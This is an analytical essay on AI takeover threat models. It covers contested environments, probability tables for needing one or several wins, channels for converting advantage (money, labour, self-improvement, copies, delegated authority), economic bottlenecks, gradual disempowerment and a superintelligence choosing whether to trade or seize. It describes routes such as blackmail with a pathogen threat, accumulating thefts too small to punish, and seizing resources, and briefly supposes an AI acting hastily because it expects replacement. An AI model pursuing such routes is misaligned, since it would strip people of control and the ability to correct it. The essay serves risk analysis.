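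Taking control is easier than causing extinction, because an AI that wanted control would not have to find every remote village and could leave people to run the power stations. Since it would depend on those people, it would have reason to keep them alive, but not necessarily free. They could refuse to work, but only if enough of them saw what was happening and acted together.

### The six environments compared

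"Contested now" in the table means AI systems already match or beat skilled people at an important part of the contest. "Plausibly contestable" means AI has some of the necessary abilities and could gain the rest without first replacing most human labour. The last group covers environments where people still control the essential machinery or give the orders. Armed force could quickly move to a higher group if governments chose to delegate more of it to AI systems.

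| Environment | What AI can do now | Speed of feedback | Help it needs | What people can fall back on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Contested now** | | | | |
| Computer networks | Write exploits, find flaws, prove properties of code | Often seconds | Computers and electricity | Disconnection, backups and proven code |
| Persuasion in text | Outdo expert humans in short conversations | Seconds to minutes | Access to an audience | Existing relationships and time for effects to fade |
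| **Plausibly contestable** | | | | |
| Biology | Design proteins, give beginners modest help | Days to months | Laboratories, materials and skilled hands | Isolation and vaccines |
| Governments and firms | Do much of the work under human direction | Days to years | People who accept its decisions | Courts, elections and the right to stop using it |
| **Still dependent on people** | | | | |
| Armed force | Help to choose targets | Minutes for a hit, much longer for a mistake | Commanders, crews and weapons | Refusing orders and fighting without AI |
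| Physical production | Plan work and control some existing machines | Hours to years | Builders, technicians, chip factories and power stations | Manual operation and cutting off supplies |

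## Whether winning in one environment leads to winning in others

An AI that won every contest on computer networks would still face people who could cut its cables or refuse to unload its ships. In some takeover scenarios, winning in one environment is enough for the AI to take over, while in others it has to win in every environment where people could stop it.

### One win or five

As an invented example, suppose an AI competes in five environments, its chances of winning are 0.9, 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the result in one has no effect on the others. If one win is enough, the AI fails only by losing all five. The probability of that is 0.1 × 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 2%, so it succeeds about 98% of the time. If it has to win all five, its chance is 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.1, or about 0.3%.

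| Wins the AI needs | Chance of overall success |
|---|---|
| At least 1 | 98% |
| At least 2 | 75% |
| At least 3 | 31% |
| At least 4 | 5.5% |
| All 5 | 0.3% |

The AI's abilities are the same in every row. Two people could agree on its chance of winning in each of the five environments and still disagree about takeover, because one thinks the AI needs a single win and the other thinks it needs all five. Defenders must hold all five environments in the first row, but only one of them, no matter which, in the last.

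Results in real environments are correlated because some abilities, such as planning, help in all of them. An AI that wins in the hardest environment therefore probably wins in the easier ones too. In the extreme case, one unknown quantity, such as the AI's overall capability, determines every result. The AI then wins somewhere 90% of the time and everywhere 10% of the time. Compared with independent results, this correlation slightly lowers the chance of at least one win but makes winning everywhere about 30 times as likely.

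Failing in one environment also lowers an AI's chances in others, because people who catch it hacking a bank will look more closely at everything else it does. If the first failure led to a shutdown, an AI that needed one win would get only one try, and its chance of success would fall from 98% to at most 90%.

Conversion, by contrast, makes winning all five environments more likely. If winning the first gave the AI enough money and allies to raise its chance in each of the other four to 80%, its chance of winning all five would rise from 0.3% to 37% (0.9 × 0.8^4). Conversion therefore helps an AI far more if it needs several wins than if it needs only one.

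Doing damage comes closest to requiring a win in only one environment. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, compares the economy to a chain only as strong as its weakest link. Weak links slow the benefits of AI but may speed up the risks, because breaking one link can do great damage. His example is someone using an AI that is superhuman at software engineering to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

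Keeping control is much closer to the case where the AI needs all five. An AI that crashed the banks would not own their assets, and it might lose its own electricity in the chaos. To stay in control, it would have to protect its hardware, keep supplies coming and stop armed people from reaching either. In Bostrom's story, the AI does this in sequence, using each win to get the next. Carlsmith's scenario of many small losses of power belongs somewhere in the middle of the table.

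An AI that won in one environment could use blackmail to win in others. For example, an AI that could credibly threaten to release a pathogen might force people to keep its power stations running. But it would have to keep the threat credible for years while people worked hard to remove it.

### Five channels of conversion

Money is the most flexible channel, because it buys servers, parts and legal help from sellers who rarely ask what a customer is planning. But nobody sells command of an army on the open market, a bank can freeze an account, and buying a lot of something scarce pushes up its price. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) expects that if AI could do all human mental work, investors would bid against one another for machinery and construction workers, making physical goods more expensive at first. An AI that wanted its own chip factory would be bidding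 against the world's richest companies.

An AI can also get physical work done by directing people it has hired or persuaded. The essay *The Industrial Explosion* estimates that AI-directed human labour might raise physical output about tenfold without advanced robots. It multiplies three rough guesses: individual workers become twice as productive, organisations become three times as productive, and twice as many people do manual work. If each factor were 1.5 instead, output would rise to only about 3.4 times its current level. Even that would be an enormous change, but people would still be doing the work and could stop.

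Research can open closed environments, as quinine and steamboats did for Europeans in Africa. An AI might begin by improving itself, as in Bostrom's story, but *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) explains that this feedback loop may weaken if human labour, computing power or data runs short. If a company runs ten times as many AI researchers with the same computing power for experiments, many of them will be left waiting for results.

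MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, give the Xerox 914 photocopier of 1959 as an example of a feedback loop that dies out. It saved researchers trips to the library, including those designing the next photocopier, but the effect was far too small to sustain itself. For AI software to keep improving rapidly through such a loop, each doubling of research effort has to make the software at least twice as good. If each doubling of effort produced only half a doubling of quality, the gains would add up to 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2 doublings, and progress would stop at four times the starting level. MacAskill and Moorhouse think there is a roughly even chance that the software loop would sustain itself.

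Copying an AI turns computing power directly into labour, which is the basis of Karnofsky's argument from numbers. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine starting with the equivalent of 100,000 expert researchers. On the trends they describe, total AI research effort grows about 25-fold a year, so it would overtake the world's roughly ten million human researchers in about a year and a half. But additional researchers get in one another's way, and MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that 100 times as much research effort speeds up progress only about 30 times. Copying an AI also adds only the kinds of labour it can already do.

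The last channel is delegated authority. An AI that runs a company's purchasing can spend money, choose suppliers and perhaps decide which other AI systems the company uses. Authority often leads to more authority in this way, but it has limits, since a purchasing manager can't give orders to the police. People can take the authority back as long as they notice a problem and still know how to do the work themselves.

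### Bottlenecks

The space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986 because a rubber seal failed, and the quality of its other parts made no difference. Economists call inputs complements if having more of one does little good without more of the others. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, model the whole economy this way. With only two kinds of work, equally important, their production function becomes:

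Y = (½ × M^(−7/3) + ½ × H^(−7/3))^(−3/7)

- Y is total output.
- M is the amount of work that machines do.
- H is the amount of work that people do.
- The exponents follow from an elasticity of substitution of 0.3. The elasticity measures how easily more of one input can make up for less of another, and any value below 1 makes the inputs complements.

| Machine work (M) | Human work (H) | Output (Y) |
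|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.34 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 1.35 |
| 10 | 2 | 2.67 |

Ten times as much machine work raises output by 34%, and an unlimited amount adds almost nothing more. If human work then doubles too, output doubles.

The history of computing fits this pattern. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) quotes Jones's observation that a desktop computer has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, yet its owner is not 100 million times more productive. Jones and Tonetti add that the share of American business income paid for computers has fallen from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, because prices fell faster than use grew. They also calculate that if machines had improved just as much but no new tasks had been automated after 1950, 87% of the productivity growth up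 to 2023 would not have happened.

For an economy, the range of tasks machines can do matters more than how well they do any one of them. An AI trying to run its own supply chain would have the same problem, and its skill at coding would not make up for being unable to replace an electrical transformer. The formula is a poor guide to a single attack, however, because breaking something takes far fewer inputs than producing it.

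Bottlenecks also become less restrictive if people can move to them. Suppose machines can do 19 of every 20 tasks without limit. If the number of people on the remaining tasks stays the same, the formula allows output to grow only about 3.6-fold. But Binder points out that workers freed from the other tasks could move to the remaining ones. With 20 times as many people on those tasks, output could grow 20-fold before the economy ran out of workers.

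This reply assumes that displaced office workers can learn the remaining task and are willing to do it. If an AI had taken control by force, those workers would be doing the one job it depended on, which would give them a lot of bargaining power.

### The technological and industrial explosion

MacAskill and Moorhouse think bottlenecks will slow AI-driven progress much less than this. They argue that once AI matches human researchers, a century's worth of technological progress will probably take less than a decade. They estimate that this would require research effort to grow about 600-fold over the decade, roughly doubling every year. In their conservative scenario, AI research effort grows ten-million-fold in that time, even though training runs get no larger.

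They accept that research also needs laboratories, equipment and physical work, so they model research input as C^0.7 × P^0.3, where C is thinking and P is everything physical. If thinking grows 10,000-fold and nothing else changes, research input still grows about 630-fold (10,000^0.7). With the same weights but Jones and Tonetti's elasticity of 0.3, research input would grow only about 1.7-fold, however much thinking grew.

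Most of the disagreement about explosive progress is therefore about how well thinking can replace physical work. MacAskill and Moorhouse base their 0.7 on the share of research spending that goes to labour, while Jones and Tonetti rely on studies of how labour and capital combine in today's economy. Neither formula comes from data on AI researchers. In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse also try a more pessimistic model, in which extra researchers eventually find almost nothing useful to do while they wait for experiments. They concede that the case for a century of progress in a decade is no longer clear under this model.

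They expect thinking to replace a lot of physical work, because AIs doing research could run simulations, reuse old data and spend millions of years' worth of thought on designing the most informative experiments. These AIs could also direct people, and later robots, to run more experiments. They also reply that overall progress is an average across fields, so rapid advances in mathematics and computer science can offset slow ones in medicine. This may be enough for a century's worth of progress on average, but a takeover is more demanding, because an AI that needs more robots can't make up for the shortage with advances in mathematics.

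Robots are central to what MacAskill and Moorhouse call the industrial explosion. In the past, building more machines eventually meant finding more people to run them. If AI and robots could do that work, factories could build more factories, and production could keep doubling. Binder estimates how quickly this could happen by using input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. Using American data from 2017 for 402 industries, he finds that a fully automated economy could double its physical output roughly every year, or in well under two years once he allows for construction delays. *The Industrial Explosion* also gives a doubling time of about a year for fully automated production with current physical technology.

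Binder's result is less strange given that people today consume about four-fifths of what they produce, partly because extra factories would have no one to staff them. A $30,000 robot that did $30-an-hour work around the clock would pay for itself in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks, so investors would have a strong incentive to build more. Growth would be slower at first because the world has few such robots and few of the machine tools for making them. Binder expects electricity generation to take about four years to double the first time and another two to double again.

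Jones and Tonetti agree that growth could explode, but only once machines take over the last weak links. In their model, growth reaches just 2.5% a year by 2075 if AI continues the patterns of past automation, but explodes around 2060 if the whole economy automates as quickly as the computer industry has. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) criticises even Jones's fastest scenario, in which growth reaches 13% a year by 2040, as too slow. The blogger expects automation to happen earlier and growth to reach at least 30% as a result. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the gap between the two groups' forecasts to their views on weak links.

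The two sides are answering somewhat different questions. Binder starts from an AI that can do any mental work a person can, including controlling a robot, and says that current systems are not close to this. His calculation is good evidence that such an AI would transform industry quickly, but little evidence that an AI with today's uneven abilities would, because the last few tasks could remain a problem for years.

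An industrial explosion would make it much easier for whoever controlled it to turn an advantage in one environment into an advantage in others. Military power depends heavily on production, and if output doubled every year, a country two years ahead would produce four times as much as its rival. People could own all the factories, so the explosion would not in itself be an AI takeover. But it would remove one of the main obstacles to a takeover, which is that AI systems need human workers to keep them running.

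### Rebuilding the environment

People may also change an environment to suit AI, so an AI might not have to become good at operating in it as it is now. A warehouse robot that would get stuck in a cluttered stockroom works well on a flat floor with coded markers and no people in the way. Clearing the floor is often cheaper than buying a more capable robot.

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect robots shaped like people to be popular at first, because most equipment is designed for human hands. Later, they think, it would be more efficient to redesign the equipment. Binder makes the same point about tools, which need no handle or trigger if they attach directly to a robot's arm. He notes that AI coding agents already work without typing on keyboards.

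Institutions can change in ways that favor AI. A court that accepted only digital filings in a standard format would be easier for AI to deal with than one that relied on live argument. A company could replace meetings with written records that an AI can search, and a government could let AI systems approve routine permits. Each change would make the work faster, and together they could make AI strong in an environment where it had been weak, even if the AI itself did not improve.

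These changes also affect what people can fall back on. If a power station's owner removes the manual controls because no one uses them, its engineers can no longer run it by hand in an emergency. People could choose to keep such controls, as some countries have kept paper ballots even though computers count faster. But a company that keeps trained staff and manual equipment it almost never uses will have higher costs than a competitor that doesn't.

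### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue that this process could leave humans with little influence without any AI seeking power. People would keep choosing AI over humans because it was cheaper or better. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) summarises how this argument applies to three areas. In the economy, AI replaces workers and then decision-makers. In culture, AI produces more of what people read and watch, and may exploit their weaknesses. In politics, the state comes to rely on an AI bureaucracy that is effective but leaves citizens with little say.

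The argument depends on the idea that institutions serve people because they need them. Governments need citizens as taxpayers and soldiers, and companies need them as workers. Binder, who makes a similar argument about full automation, compares the result to states that get their revenue from oil and so can ignore their people. Losses in one area could also cause losses in another. People who no longer earned wages would have less money to influence politics, and a government that needed them less might do less to protect their incomes.

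Voluntary handover resembles the case in which an AI must win all five environments, except that no one is defending them. If people were 90% likely to hand over each environment and the decisions were independent, they would hand over all five 59% of the time (0.9^5). The real figure would be higher because each handover makes the next more tempting.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* objects that this process would probably leave some people in charge. If AI systems do what their owners want, it is not obvious why the leaders of powerful states and AI companies would lose control of them. The essay accepts that most people could lose their influence, but argues that power would then be concentrated among a few humans.

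Defenders of the gradual argument reply that someone can keep formal power but lose real control. British officials still collect taxes in the king's name, but he doesn't decide how to spend them. Critics answer that British monarchs lost their power to armies rather than to efficient administration. Parliament's army defeated Charles I, who was then executed, and James II fled when an invading army arrived. The critics have the stronger case on this example, because the kings' rivals wanted power and used force to get it, which is more like an ordinary takeover than a gradual one.

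A president could lose control without a fight by signing whatever an AI recommends, like an officer who approves every target a system suggests. This could happen even if the AI is trying to be helpful. Whether it would count as a takeover depends on whether the president could still refuse its advice and find another way to govern.

Jedlička's own objection is that these scenarios treat society as passive. They include feedback that makes the problem worse but none that slows it down. But people form unions and parties, protest and strike, and their beliefs about the future affect what happens. A bank can fail because its customers expect it to, even if its finances are sound. Jedlička thinks the expectation of very powerful AI could likewise cause upheaval before such AI exists, and might redirect or reverse its adoption.

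Organised opposition seems likely if many people lose their jobs at once, but it may not be enough, because a country that restricts AI has to compete with those that don't. Protest helped persuade Germany to close its last nuclear power stations in 2023, while China went on building new ones. That difference mattered little to Germany's security. But if automated factories were doubling their output every year or two, a country that held back could soon be much weaker than its neighbours.

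### When a stronger AI would trade

An AI strong enough to take what it wanted might still prefer to trade. *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2026) considers an artificial superintelligence (ASI) that wants to make as many paperclips as possible and cares nothing for human welfare. The ASI needs zinc, which humans own, and must choose whether to buy or steal it.

In the simplest version, humans can punish theft, and the ASI buys the zinc if it expects them to. But humans will punish a theft only if doing so leaves them better off than tolerating it. An AI could therefore get away with many thefts that are each too small to be worth punishing. This is one way Carlsmith's small losses of power could add up.

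Thompson then removes the threat of punishment but has several ASIs control different areas, so people can move some of their production away from one that takes too much. An ASI that plans ahead will therefore take only part of what they make. In the next version, a single ASI dominates and people cannot move their production away, but it still has a reason to limit what it takes, because people who lose everything will produce less in future.

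Suppose that seizing everything gives the ASI 100 units of zinc now and 10 in every later year, while a moderate tax gives it 40 every year, starting now. If the ASI values each year's zinc at 90% of the previous year's, it values the tax at 40 ÷ 0.1 = 400 units and seizure at 100 + 90 = 190, so it taxes. If the rate is 50%, the tax is worth 80 and seizure 110, so it seizes. The two options are worth the same when the rate is two-thirds.

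Thompson's final version involves an ASI that gets only one chance to take anything. If humans produce just enough to live on, there is little to steal, and the ASI may pay in advance for zinc they have yet to produce. He bases this on a study of trade with bandits in precolonial Africa. This ASI can steal, trade or leave people alone, but it can't use threats to make them produce more. Slave owners relied on such threats. Thompson discusses slavery separately and argues that a patient owner would keep slaves healthy enough to work.

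Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires three conditions at once: humans can't credibly punish the ASI, they can't leave, and the ASI is short-sighted. He expects a digital mind to be patient because it could last indefinitely. That seems too confident, since an AI that expected its developer to replace it next month would have little reason to wait. Thompson does warn that designing AI systems to care only about the short term, which some researchers propose for safety, could make a powerful one more likely to seize things.

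The argument is more reassuring about extinction than about takeover. An ASI that taxes people who cannot resist or leave has already taken control, and Thompson himself calls it a "rational autocrat".

It also depends on the ASI needing what humans produce. If robots could work the mines after a seizure, the ASI might get 50 units in every later year instead of 10. Seizure would then be better for the ASI than a tax of 40 however patient it was, and more patience would increase seizure's advantage. Thompson suggests that people could pay a self-sufficient ASI to limit the harm it does them, but they would need to have something it wanted and couldn't take.

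A stronger party can gain from trade even if it is better at everything, because its time is more valuable elsewhere. Thompson uses this to explain why an ASI might leave zinc mining to humans. But people also use land, energy and water. If a mine worker produced $20 worth of zinc a day and the resources supporting that worker could produce $50 worth with machines, the ASI would gain more by taking the resources. An industrial explosion would make such cases more likely, so people's bargaining power would probably be greatest before one began.
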